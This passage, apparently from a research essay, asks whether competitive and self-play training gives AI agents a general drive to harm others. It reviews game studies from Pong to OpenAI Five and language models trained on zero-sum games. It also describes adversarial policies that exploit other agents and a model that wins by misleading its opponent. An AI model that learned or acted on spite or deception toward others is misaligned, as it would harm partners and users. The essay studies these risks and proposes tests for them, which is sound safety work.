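Low scores don't always mean sabotage, either. Lauffer and colleagues also used their method to look for weaknesses in a cook trained by self-play. The cook scored 240 with its own copy but only 4.6 with a partner the method found. Its strategy relied on both players moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the partner moved counterclockwise, which is also a good way to cook. Anyone testing for a drive to harm would need to look at what the agents did as well as their scores.

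The constraint prevents harm that only a spiteful agent would choose, but not harm that a selfish agent would also choose. In Lauffer and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver who stays on course while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1, and a crash gives each −10. The adversary stays on course with or without the constraint, because that is the best reply to a driver who swerves. In a zero-sum game the constraint makes no difference, because the best reply already minimises the other player's reward. The method has no formal guarantee of success, it made adversarial diversity about three times slower, and the researchers tested it only in small games.

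### The words around the game

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that the discriminator in a GAN can equally be seen as a teacher that shows the generator how to improve, and that this view had not changed the mathematics. Unlike these networks, a language model can read a description of its own situation, so a harmless objective could still teach it something about opponents if the prompt presents the task as a fight.

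Neither preference learning nor GRPO needs such a prompt. The model can be shown only the user's question, with no sign that a rival exists. In the invented model of the duellist, reward strengthened the harm signal because that signal was on whenever a strike was rewarded. Here the signal would be off throughout training, so reward would not strengthen it.

A developer might add a line telling the model that it is competing with another model and must beat it. This doesn't change the scoring or give the model a way to hurt its rival, but it may bring out what the model has learned from human writing about rivalry, much as the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" changed how language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma. GRPO gives the same advantage to every word of an answer, including any reasoning the model writes first. If that reasoning expresses contempt for the rival, a correct answer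 reinforces the contempt as well as the arithmetic.

Training would not reinforce contempt overall if it appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, just as circling gained the duellist nothing. Contempt would grow only if it accompanied better answers, perhaps because a model that treats a problem as a fight checks its work more carefully. This is a guess, but it is easy to test. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same scoring, adding the line about a rival to only one copy's prompts. Both copies would then play a game in which they can hurt a partner, without that line in their prompts. Since the scoring was identical, any consistent difference between them would have to come from the added line.

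## What self-play and league training have produced in game-playing agents

Most of the well-known agents trained by competition date from before 2025, and researchers built them to see how well they could play. The most useful results for judging harm come from studies that changed only the reward in a game, so any difference in how the agents treated each other must come from the reward.

### One number in Pong

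In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained a separate neural network to control each paddle in Pong, a video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. A player who missed the ball always lost 1 point, and the other player received a reward ρ, which the team set between −1 and 1 for each training run.

The number ρ is the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff, with the sign reversed. Suppose a player's own payoff is −1 for missing the ball and 0 otherwise. If it also values the other player's payoff with weight *w*, the other's miss is worth −*w* to it, so ρ = −*w*. The training runs therefore ranged from fully spiteful rewards, where the game is zero-sum, to fully shared ones.

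| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Equivalent *w* | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −1 | 1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

When ρ, the reward for scoring in Pong, is 0 or less, players can only lose points by starting a rally, so they learned not to serve. The game then restarted only when one of them served through an occasional random move, which took about 400 frames. At ρ = −1, they sometimes moved both paddles to the edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across, which kept it in play almost indefinitely.

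Long rallies appeared only when the reward for scoring a point was −0.75 or lower. At −0.5, rallies were slightly shorter than those between rivals, although the players hit far fewer awkward shots off the walls. Tampuu and colleagues think that better reward estimates might have produced clear cooperation sooner.

The same kind of network became a rival or a partner depending on one reward parameter, ρ, so Pong doesn't by itself make agents hostile. But the team trained new networks for each value of ρ and tested each pair only with the reward it had trained on. Either a general drive to harm opponents or a strategy limited to that setting would have produced these results.

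To test whether the effects of competitive training carry over, one could switch a competitive pair to the cooperative reward, let it keep learning, and compare it with an untrained pair learning under the same reward. The further learning is necessary because the screen doesn't show the reward, so the players couldn't otherwise tell that the game had changed. If the competitive pair took longer to cooperate, something would have carried over from its earlier training, though it might only be a habit of hitting angled shots.

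### Agents that left each other alone

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) put two agents in a simulated room and varied how competitive their reward was. The agents could hit each other with a short weapon, pick up items that restored health, and survive longer by staying inside a shrinking safe zone.

In the least competitive version, each agent earned 1 point for every step it was alive, and the episode lasted until both died. These agents didn't look for each other, but they almost always attacked when the other came within reach. In the middle version, a dead agent also lost 1 point per step, and the episode ended as soon as only one agent was left. These agents learned not to hurt each other. In one variant, they constantly swung their weapons at empty air but almost stopped when an opponent came into range.

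The likely reason is that killing the opponent ended the episode, so the killer stopped earning points. An agent that could expect to live another 300 steps would have given up as many as 300 points by killing its opponent. In the least competitive version, an agent lost nothing by killing and had more healing items left for it. Fanti also ran two-against-two versions, in which one death did not end the episode, and there the agents almost always attacked opponents within reach.

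The agents therefore probably held back out of self-interest. Their attacks were probably also self-interested, or else accidental and the result of indifference to the opponent. Making the reward more competitive did not always lead to more harm. A third version, which added 100 points for a kill and subtracted 100 for dying, produced inconsistent results. Some episodes ended in an early kill, while in others the agents never interacted.

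Fanti trained agents in each version for 10 million steps, far fewer than comparable projects, and judged their conduct partly by watching them. He didn't move agents from one version to another, so the study can't show whether the peaceful ones would have stayed peaceful if killing carried no penalty.

### Wrestling and wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), simulated bodies with two or four legs competed in several physical contests, including sumo wrestling. Early in training, they earned small rewards for skills such as standing up. The researchers phased these out, so only the result counted for most of training. The wrestlers learned to charge, knock opponents over with their heads, and step aside at the edge of the ring to make a charging opponent miss.

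A sumo win was worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000, but a draw also gave both players −1,000, so the game was not quite zero-sum. As a result, selfish and spiteful wrestlers value draws differently. A selfish wrestler prefers an even chance of winning or losing, worth 0 on average, to a certain draw. A spiteful wrestler with *w* = −1, which subtracts its opponent's points from its own, values a win at 2,000, a loss at −2,000 and a draw at 0, so it is indifferent between the two options. It would settle for more draws and collect less reward, so training would slightly favour the selfish wrestler.

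Bansal and colleagues also tested a wrestler without an opponent. They filled the part of its input that described the opponent with zeros and hit the wrestler with gusts of simulated wind, which it had never met in training. For comparison, they ran the same test on an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent. At the weakest force, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. At the strongest, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

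OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports that an agent trained at sumo wrestling stayed upright in simulated wind, while agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately". This is a real case of transfer, but a smaller one than the comparison implies, because the wrestler had trained to keep its balance while being pushed and the walkers had not. An agent trained alone against random shoves might have done equally well, so the advantage may owe little to competition.

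The test included no other agent, so it could reveal a skill but not a drive to harm others. Placing a second, motionless body in the ring could have shown whether the wrestler would attack it, but the wrestler might have done so simply because the test resembled a match.

After long training, the wrestlers became good at beating the opponents they trained against but did badly against wrestlers from a separate training run. Practising only against their opponent's latest version was the worst method. Two-legged wrestlers trained this way won 25 per cent of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that practised against versions from the later half of training won 63 per cent. Training three wrestlers together, with each facing the others and their past versions, also helped the two-legged ones. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later found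 that larger groups of opponents produced stronger four-legged wrestlers.

### Winning by falling over

Wrestling agents trained against varied opponents still had strange weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the agents that Bansal's team had released and trained new opponents solely to beat them. The frozen agents had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The new opponents, called *adversarial policies*, trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many.

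In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial policy won 86 per cent of the time by lying on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner fall over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then stopped the runner from seeing where its opponent was. The blinded runner beat the adversarial policy 99 per cent of the time, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The adversarial policy had won because seeing it made the runner's network malfunction.

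Gleave's team made it easier for a blocker to win without staying upright, because they counted any stopped runner as a win. Bansal's team had given a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and none if it had fallen.

Adversarial policies can look hostile because they do nothing except make an opponent fail. However, the behaviour they learn can be specific to one opponent, which is very different from a general drive to harm. In two-legged sumo, where falling over loses the match, one such policy knelt in the middle of the ring. It won 88 per cent of matches against one victim, which fell while trying to tackle it. The same approach won only 62 and 45 per cent against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents managed.

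In a follow-up experiment, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runner. These won at least as often as the first had, by lying down and tripping the runner, and this also worked on the original runner. Tripping works on any opponent with legs and doesn't depend on a flaw in its network, as the confusing posture did. Defences that remove such flaws may therefore push adversaries towards more general ways of doing harm, even though the reward stays the same.

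*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found that self-play also left agents open to this attack in two simpler games. Agents trained against a population of opponents were harder to exploit, though adversaries trained for longer could still exploit them. Both studies measured who won the game, and neither tested agents in a setting where winning no longer mattered.

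### AlphaStar's league

Self-play can go round in circles, as when an agent learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, and then scissors with rock again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind used league training to avoid this with AlphaStar. The agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. They then played one another and frozen copies of past agents in a league, which produced almost 900 distinct players in 44 days.

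The league trained three types of agent. *Main agents*, the ones DeepMind wanted to use, played against copies of themselves and against the whole league, past and present. *Main exploiters* played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The main agents choose many of their opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which picks harder opponents more often. If *x* is an agent's chance of beating a particular opponent, the probability of playing that opponent is proportional to

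(1 − *x*)^*p*,

where *p* is a positive number that controls how strongly the method favours hard opponents. Take *p* = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games. It can't raise its reward much by crushing weak opponents, because it hardly ever meets them.

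Exploiters in the AlphaStar league get the same reward as every other agent, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the league's three types of agent differ only in whom they play, when the league saves a copy of them, and how often it resets them to the imitation stage. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise, and describes them as focused on exposing the main agent's flaws rather than on winning against everyone. This could suggest that exploiters have a goal other than winning, but the designers intend the help and the exploiters are not rewarded for it. If the main agent improves, the exploiter loses more often.

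As in any two-player zero-sum game, the exploiter's reward is equally consistent with wanting to win and wanting the opponent to lose. Neither desire would have much time to develop, though, because the league resets a main exploiter once it beats all the main agents in more than 70 per cent of games or runs out of time. The agent that DeepMind released had learned to withstand exploiters but had never been trained as one.

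Main agents face hundreds of opponents, but always in StarCraft, so the game's own cues are present in every rewarded match. In the invented model of the duellist, a variety of games widened the habit. Facing many opponents in one game may therefore not make main agents more likely to acquire a general drive.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the public StarCraft server, where it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. The result shows that its skill carried over to unfamiliar human opponents in the same game, but it does not show how AlphaStar would treat an ally.

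Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute and data that league training needs. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league with fewer computers and found that exploiters needed more than ten days for a single training period. With shorter periods, they were too weak to challenge the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to train exploiters with less data. Its main exploiter is trained to find only strategies that defeat the main agent, so its objective is again to beat a chosen opponent.

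### Seven players who cannot talk

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, but one player's units can still support another's, so success depends heavily on reading the others' intentions.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), each surviving player's score in a draw is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. A player with 10 centres facing two rivals with 12 each scores 100/388, or 26 per cent. If the rivals have 17 and 7 instead, it scores 23 per cent. A player can therefore gain when centres pass from its strongest rival to its weakest, even if it takes none itself, so players often have reason to help each other although the game is zero-sum.

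Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. It became better than human experts at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did badly against six agents trained on human games. The researchers concluded that DORA had learned a way of playing that works among agents who share it but is incompatible with how people usually play.

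The outsider's poor scores in the first result could suggest that the DORAs ganged up on it, but it would also score poorly if it misread their habits. Comparing how often each DORA attacked the outsider with how often it attacked the other DORAs, at similar points in the game, would help separate the two explanations.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) confirms that DORA plays poorly with agents other than itself. It addresses this by penalising an agent for straying too far from a model of human play. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) explains why self-play is safer in two-player zero-sum games than in cooperative ones. In cooperative games, several conventions can work, and agents settle on one that new partners don't know. Training with the same partner in many environments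 made agents better at working with new partners.

DORA's habits failed with new players, even though the board and rules were the same. An inclination to harm people in a warehouse would have to generalize much further from the game. This is some reason to doubt that self-play readily produces such an inclination, but the evidence is limited because DORA's skill failed, while its motives may have been unchanged.

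### Partners who changed the outcome

Training partners can affect whether agents learn to cooperate in games where both sides can gain. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a mixed group of opponents learned to cooperate, while agents trained only against one other learner ended up defecting against each other. Training in a varied league therefore need not make agents harsher if the game allows mutual gain.

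The same study trained agents against an opponent that adapted to them within a match, and they learned to extort it by pushing it into accepting a worse deal. When two of these agents then trained against each other, each one's pressure gradually moved the other towards cooperation. They became less exploitative once their partner was harder to exploit, which fits a strategy that depends on context better than a fixed drive. However, extortion had always increased their own reward, so these agents were never tested on whether they would harm an opponent for no gain.

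Aggression also varied with the partner in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), where agents could "zap" each other. Cooperative agents playing their own copies attempted about 11,000 zaps. A version that could switch its approach attempted about 60,000 against an ordinary reinforcement learner. Both the agent and the partner differed, so it is unclear how much of the increase was a response to the partner.

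In these studies, balance is the only thing researchers saw an agent carry from a contest into a task with no opponent. None of them measured how often an agent trained only to win attacks a partner whose losses earn it nothing. The closest existing experiment tested the reverse, using a language model. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained the model to cooperate in one game, then placed it in a different one with instructions to exploit others. The model's trades succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for the same model without the training.

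## Team against team: cooperation inside, hostility outside

In a *two-team zero-sum game*, teammates share one reward and the other team gets the negative of that reward. An agent trained this way practises helping its teammates and defeating its opponents in the same match, so it could become loyal to its own side, hostile to the other side, or both.

All of these agents earn the same training reward. Suppose two agents play against two others, and call an agent's social weight on its teammate *v* and on each opponent *w*. If its team gets *R*, each opponent gets −*R*, and the agent values the result at

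*U* = *R* + *v* × *R* − 2*w* × *R* = (1 + *v* − 2*w*) × *R*.

A selfish agent (*v* = 0, *w* = 0) values the result at *R*. A loyal agent (*v* = 1, *w* = 0) values it at 2*R*, and a hostile agent (*v* = 0, *w* = −1) values it at 3*R*. An agent that is both loyal and hostile (*v* = 1, *w* = −1) values it at 4*R*. All four prefer winning to losing and rank gambles the same way, as the agents in the duel did.

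### The reward behind OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play the game, and in April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions. Copies of a single network controlled its five heroes. In 80 per cent of training games the opposing team used the same version of the network, and in the rest it used an older one.

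A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes and 20,000 steps, so a reward for the result alone gives little guidance on any one move. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes extra rewards for events that human players generally consider good. Every hero on a team gets 5 when the team wins and 2.25 when it destroys an outer tower. A hero also gets 0.006 for each unit of gold it gains and 0.002 for each unit of experience, and loses 1 when it dies.

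The reward for killing an enemy hero was −0.6, but only because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Heroes also earned 0.15 for each "denial", which means killing one of their own side's weak soldiers so that the other team can't collect the gold and experience for it.

The designers added up these terms, then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. Berner and colleagues explain that only one team can win, so anything that benefits one team hurts the other. OpenAI (2018) had given a more specific reason when it announced the system, "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations".

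For example, if one hero on each team picks up 300 gold without a fight, each of them earns 1.8 before the subtraction, and both teams could keep collecting rewards by leaving each other alone. After the subtraction, each team's rewards add up to 0. Berner and colleagues are right that extra gold for both teams brings neither closer to winning, but the subtraction also means that the network never receives a reward for an arrangement that suits both sides. In Fanti's survival game, agents learned to spare each other because they both earned more that way, and OpenAI Five had no chance to learn the same.

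### Team spirit

Berner and colleagues also had to decide how much teammates should share. They used a number between 0 and 1, called *team spirit* and written τ, and calculated each hero's reward, before subtracting the enemy average, as

(1 − τ) × own score + τ × team's average score.

For example, suppose a hero kills an enemy and gains 200 gold and 100 experience. Ignoring the rewards for changes in health, the killer scores 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8 and the victim scores −1. The rewards after the subtraction depend on team spirit.

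| Hero | Own score | Reward at τ = 0 | Reward at τ = 0.5 | Reward at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Each of the killer's teammates | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Victim | −1 | −1.16 | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| Each of the victim's teammates | 0 | −0.16 | −0.26 | −0.36 |

The killer's team gets a total reward of 1.8 at every level of team spirit, with 0.8 from the killer's gains and 1 from the victim's death. It would get the same reward if one of its heroes picked up 300 gold while the enemy gained nothing. Under this reward scheme, helping one's own side and harming the other are therefore interchangeable.

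Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 over the training of OpenAI Five. Low values worked better at first because they made it easier to learn which of a hero's own actions had earned the reward. But low values also let heroes keep more of their own rewards, which gave them reason to compete with their teammates. downes.ca's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team with inhuman precision* reports that the bots at first learned to steal kills from their teammates, and began to work together once the designers turned team spirit up.

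Raising team spirit also changes the incentive to hurt enemies, which is easy to miss. Collecting the terms for one hero gives

reward = [(5 − 4τ) × own score + τ × teammates' total − enemies' total] / 5.

Dividing by the weight on the hero's own score gives social weights of τ/(5 − 4τ) on each teammate and −1/(5 − 4τ) on each enemy.

| Team spirit | Weight on each teammate | Weight on each enemy |
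|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

At the starting value of 0.3, a hero should give up a point of its own score only if doing so makes an enemy lose more than 3.8 points. At 1, it should do so for any enemy loss greater than 1 point. The enemy's score is subtracted in the same way at both values, but a hero that shares everything with four teammates gives less weight to its own losses. Training heroes with this reward to sacrifice their own score for the team therefore also trains them to sacrifice it to hurt the enemy.

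### How the heroes fought

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and lost badly when opponents avoided those fights. Later versions pressed hard when ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. A selfish or context-bound agent would learn this restraint, but it doesn't rule out hostility, because a hostile agent would also avoid fights that made it lose the game.

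Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the network learned only from winning and losing. It reached 155 on a skill scale where a hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights late in the game, so fighting didn't depend on direct rewards for kills or gold. The shaping account predicts that the two kinds of reward should produce different habits. Comparing the two networks' habits would have been a good test of this, but the researchers compared only their skill.

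Dota 2 gives few chances to see such a habit. Almost everything on the map is an ally, an enemy or a neutral creature that is worth gold when killed, so the heroes had little practice with anyone, apart from allies, whom they had no reason to attack.

### Unfamiliar teammates

After the match against the champions, OpenAI reported being surprised that its network could control some of a team's heroes while humans controlled the others. The network had trained only with copies of itself as teammates and needed no extra training to play with humans. Sheever, a Dota commentator who tried it, said that one of the bots "gave his life for me at some point". DORA, the Diplomacy agent, had also trained only with copies of itself, but it failed among strangers. The Dota result shows that such training doesn't always produce habits that only copies can work with.

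The same person could play alongside OpenAI Five in one game and against it in the next. The heroes treated that person as an ally or an opponent according to their team slot, which the network could read from its input. This is good evidence that its cooperation extends to new allies within Dota 2. How it would treat a former opponent outside a match is unknown, because the network can act only within the game.

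In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag with unfamiliar teammates. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player can *tag* an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The researchers trained 30 agents at once in two-against-two matches on randomly generated maps, drawing both teammates and opponents from the same 30.

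An agent's teammate in one match could therefore be its opponent in another, so lasting attachments or grudges toward particular agents would not have increased its reward. It benefited from learning to help its current teammates and stop its current opponents. If it did become hostile, the hostility would have to be toward whoever was in the role of opponent.

The agents then played in randomly mixed teams with 40 people, on maps that neither had seen. Two agents beat two humans by an average of 16 flags a game. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and they won 5 per cent of those games. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met. As in Dota 2, these tests all took place inside the game, where tagging opponents still helped a team win.

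The agents also kept track of their teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues tried to read 200 facts about the game from the activity inside an agent's network, and found one unit that was active only when the teammate was holding the flag. The same method could test whether an agent's network tracks a partner's losses, as proposed earlier.

### Rewards that evolved towards tagging

Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agents learned nothing from wins and losses alone, so they let the population find extra rewards rather than choosing them by hand. Each agent had its own table of 13 internal rewards, one for each kind of event that earns or loses points in the game. From time to time, the training procedure compared two agents by estimating whether a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. If one agent was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the stronger one's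 network and reward table, with occasional random changes of 20 per cent to the rewards.

Early on, the agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled.

Selection for wins doubled the reward for tagging without anyone deciding that it should, which is close to the Center on Long-Term Risk's idea of spite as a direct proxy. But the doubling happened in the reward table, and it doesn't establish that the agents came to value tagging for its own sake. The accompanying change in behaviour was mild. Agents defended their home base more towards the end of training, which fits the larger penalty for enemy captures.

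### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes agents that learned by playing hide-and-seek in teams. Hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Each side's new strategy forced the other to find a way to counter it. The researchers gave neither side a direct reward for using objects.

Seekers in this game do well when they can see a hider, and hiders do well when no seeker can see them, so winning involves no damage to the opponent. If competition teaches hostility towards opponents, the most literal version a seeker could learn is a drive to look at others. An agent could bring a harmful general drive out of this game only if it had learned the much more abstract goal of making the other side fail.

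The researchers also tested agents on new tasks involving abilities such as remembering hidden objects, navigating and building. On several, agents that had first played hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up better than both agents starting from scratch and agents first trained on *intrinsic motivation*, a reward for exploring. The differences were "not drastic", which the researchers take as a sign that the skills and internal features the agents had learned were tangled together and hard to adapt.

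These tests measured only abilities, but they make a broad drive to harm somewhat less likely in agents of this kind. If skill at handling boxes hardly carried over to other tasks with boxes, hostility towards opponents would probably not carry over easily to people who aren't opponents.

### Where loyalty and hostility evolve together

People often combine sacrifice for their own group with hostility to outsiders, a pattern called *parochial altruism*. In 2007, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles tried to explain how it could have evolved when both traits put the individual at a disadvantage. In their simulations of early human groups, neither trait would have lasted alone. Hostility made conflict between groups more common, and groups with more altruists tended to win those conflicts, so the two traits could spread together.

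The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a similar pressure could act on AI systems if developers train them in groups and either make resources scarce or select them by how well their group does relative to others. Capture the Flag training comes close to the second condition, because it compared teams, each made up of copies of one agent, and let the better team's network spread.

The resemblance has limits. In Choi and Bowles's account, hostility harms the hostile individual and benefits only the group, so something like a real taste for hostility is needed to explain it. Tagging an opponent helps the tagger's own team win the current match, so even a purely selfish agent would learn to do it, and there is less need to explain it by a taste for hostility.

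OpenAI Five is an odder case because the same network controlled both teams in most training games. Biologists often explain sacrifice within a group by relatedness, but in those games all ten heroes were as related as possible. Any difference in how the network treated the two sides must have come from the reward.

### A game that separates the two

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game in which players can help their own group without hurting the other. Each player belongs to one of two groups and receives some tokens. A player can keep a token, put it in a pool that benefits everyone in the player's own group, or put it in a second pool that benefits the group by the same amount and also takes money from everyone in the other group.

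For example, with two groups of three, a token is worth 2 points to a player who keeps it, and each pool gives every member of the player's group 1 point for each token the player puts into it.

| Use of a token | Player | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool that only helps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool that helps and harms | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With a weight of *v* on each teammate and *w* on each opponent, a player values keeping the token at 2, giving it to the pool that only helps teammates at 1 + 2*v*, and giving it to the pool that also harms opponents at 1 + 2*v* − 3*w*. A selfish player keeps the token. A player with *v* above 1/2 would rather give it to the group than keep it, and prefers the pool that harms opponents if *w* is negative and the other pool if *w* is positive. In a two-team zero-sum match, these players all behave alike.

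Halevy and colleagues found that people put almost all their contributions into the pool that helped their own group without harming the other. When group members could talk to each other first, they gave more to that pool but not to the harmful one. People can therefore be loyal without being hostile, at least in newly formed laboratory groups. Unlike the rival groups of boys in the Robbers Cave study, these groups had not already competed against each other.

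The game needs one change before it can test trained agents, because a player who cares only about its own group (*w* = 0) values the two pools equally. If the harmful pool pays each group member 0.9 points instead of 1, that player has a reason to avoid it. A player with *v* = 1 will then choose the harmful pool only if *w* is below −0.1, because its group gives up 0.3 points in total to take 3 points from the other group.

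A reinforcement learner can't read these rules, but it could play a version of the game in the warehouse. Each agent could put a crate on its own shelf, where it earns the agent 2 points, or carry it to the team's door, where it earns every team member 1. It could take crates for the door from a shared heap or, by walking slightly further, from the other team's finished pile. Raiding that pile corresponds to contributing to the harmful pool. The agents would first learn to carry crates with no other team present, so that this training neither rewarded nor discouraged raiding.

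One group of agents would train in two-team contests, and a matched group would train in the same arena with a team reward but no opposing team. If the contest agents shared more crates than the matched group but didn't raid more, the contests would have taught them only loyalty. If they did raid more, the experimenters would then change the colours that marked the opposing team in training. If the raids stopped, that would point to a strategy tied to the training context, while continued raids would point towards a more general drive. The agents must still be able to tell who is on their side, which is harder in hidden-role games, where language models have to work out each player's team from what the players say.

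## Language models trained on competitive games: what carried over

Researchers can test a language model outside the game it trained on much more easily than they could test AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because a new task needs only a new prompt. Most have given the models only maths tests, because they wanted to know whether games improve reasoning. A few have also looked at cooperation or lying.

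### Gains in reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, one model plays both sides of three two-player games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a version of poker with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade goods such as wheat and wood. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. After 400 training steps, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge had risen from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training it instead to copy 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7 per cent.

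The researchers then used another language model to look for habits that appeared in both poker games and maths solutions. Late in training, the trained model split its problem into cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of maths solutions, probably because few maths problems call for it. If hostility also depends on the task, it might appear in a negotiation but never in a maths test, and these benchmarks would not detect it.

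Simple Negotiation is the most likely of the three games to teach a harmful disposition. The two players value the goods differently, so a trade can leave both better off, but their rewards must add up to zero, so no trade can raise both rewards. As in the relative payoff game, the reward favours an agent that behaves as if its social weight were −1. *SPIRAL* tested the model trained on this game with reasoning benchmarks and other contests, none of which gave it a partner to treat well or badly.

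In one of those contests, Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several facts is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. Against the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 49.6 per cent of these games and the model trained on all three games won 84.0 per cent. A model that had trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, and so had never practised misleading anyone, won 79.9 per cent. Most of the gain therefore probably came from understanding instructions and playing sensibly, not from learning to deceive.

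*GameSmith* extends this kind of training to many more games. A language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games, and automatic checks confirmed that each one worked as described. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5 per cent. Self-play with win-or-loss rewards then added 2.4 points, bringing the average to 64.9 per cent.

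The researchers also varied what the model imitated. When it copied the larger model's moves without the reasoning behind them, the average fell to 28.8, well below the untrained model's. When it copied the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems instead of its games, the average reached 60.8, nearly as high as with the games. So most of the benefit came from copying worked reasoning, and little depended on having an opponent.

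With the number of example games held fixed, the average score rose from 59.1 when the model imitated games from 4 families to 63.5 when it imitated games from 23. This fits the prediction from the invented model of the duellist that varied contests would teach a broader lesson, although the lesson here was reasoning. None of the 13 benchmarks measures how the model treats another agent, so the results don't show whether variety would also broaden hostility.

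### Cooperation after competition

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did test cooperation. The researchers took a model related to the one in *SPIRAL* and trained it on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Both players get the same reward. The researchers also trained versions on only some of the games, and tested every version on Hanabi and in AutoGen, a system in which several copies of a model work together on maths and science questions.

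| Games in training | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi (harder) | AutoGen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 54.3 | 36.8 | 82.2 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and poker | 24.5 | 11.5 | 80.3 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe only | 50.5 | 29.8 | 80.2 |
| Poker only | 45.0 | 29.4 | 81.5 |

Yuan and colleagues explain the second row by saying that the agent never acquired cooperative skills because it never practised them. This is simpler than concluding that competitive training damages cooperation, as the row seems to show. Neither explanation accounts for why training on either competitive game alone gave about twice the Mini Hanabi score of training on both. Differences between training runs may be responsible. In AutoGen, all four versions beat the untrained model, which averaged 79.1.

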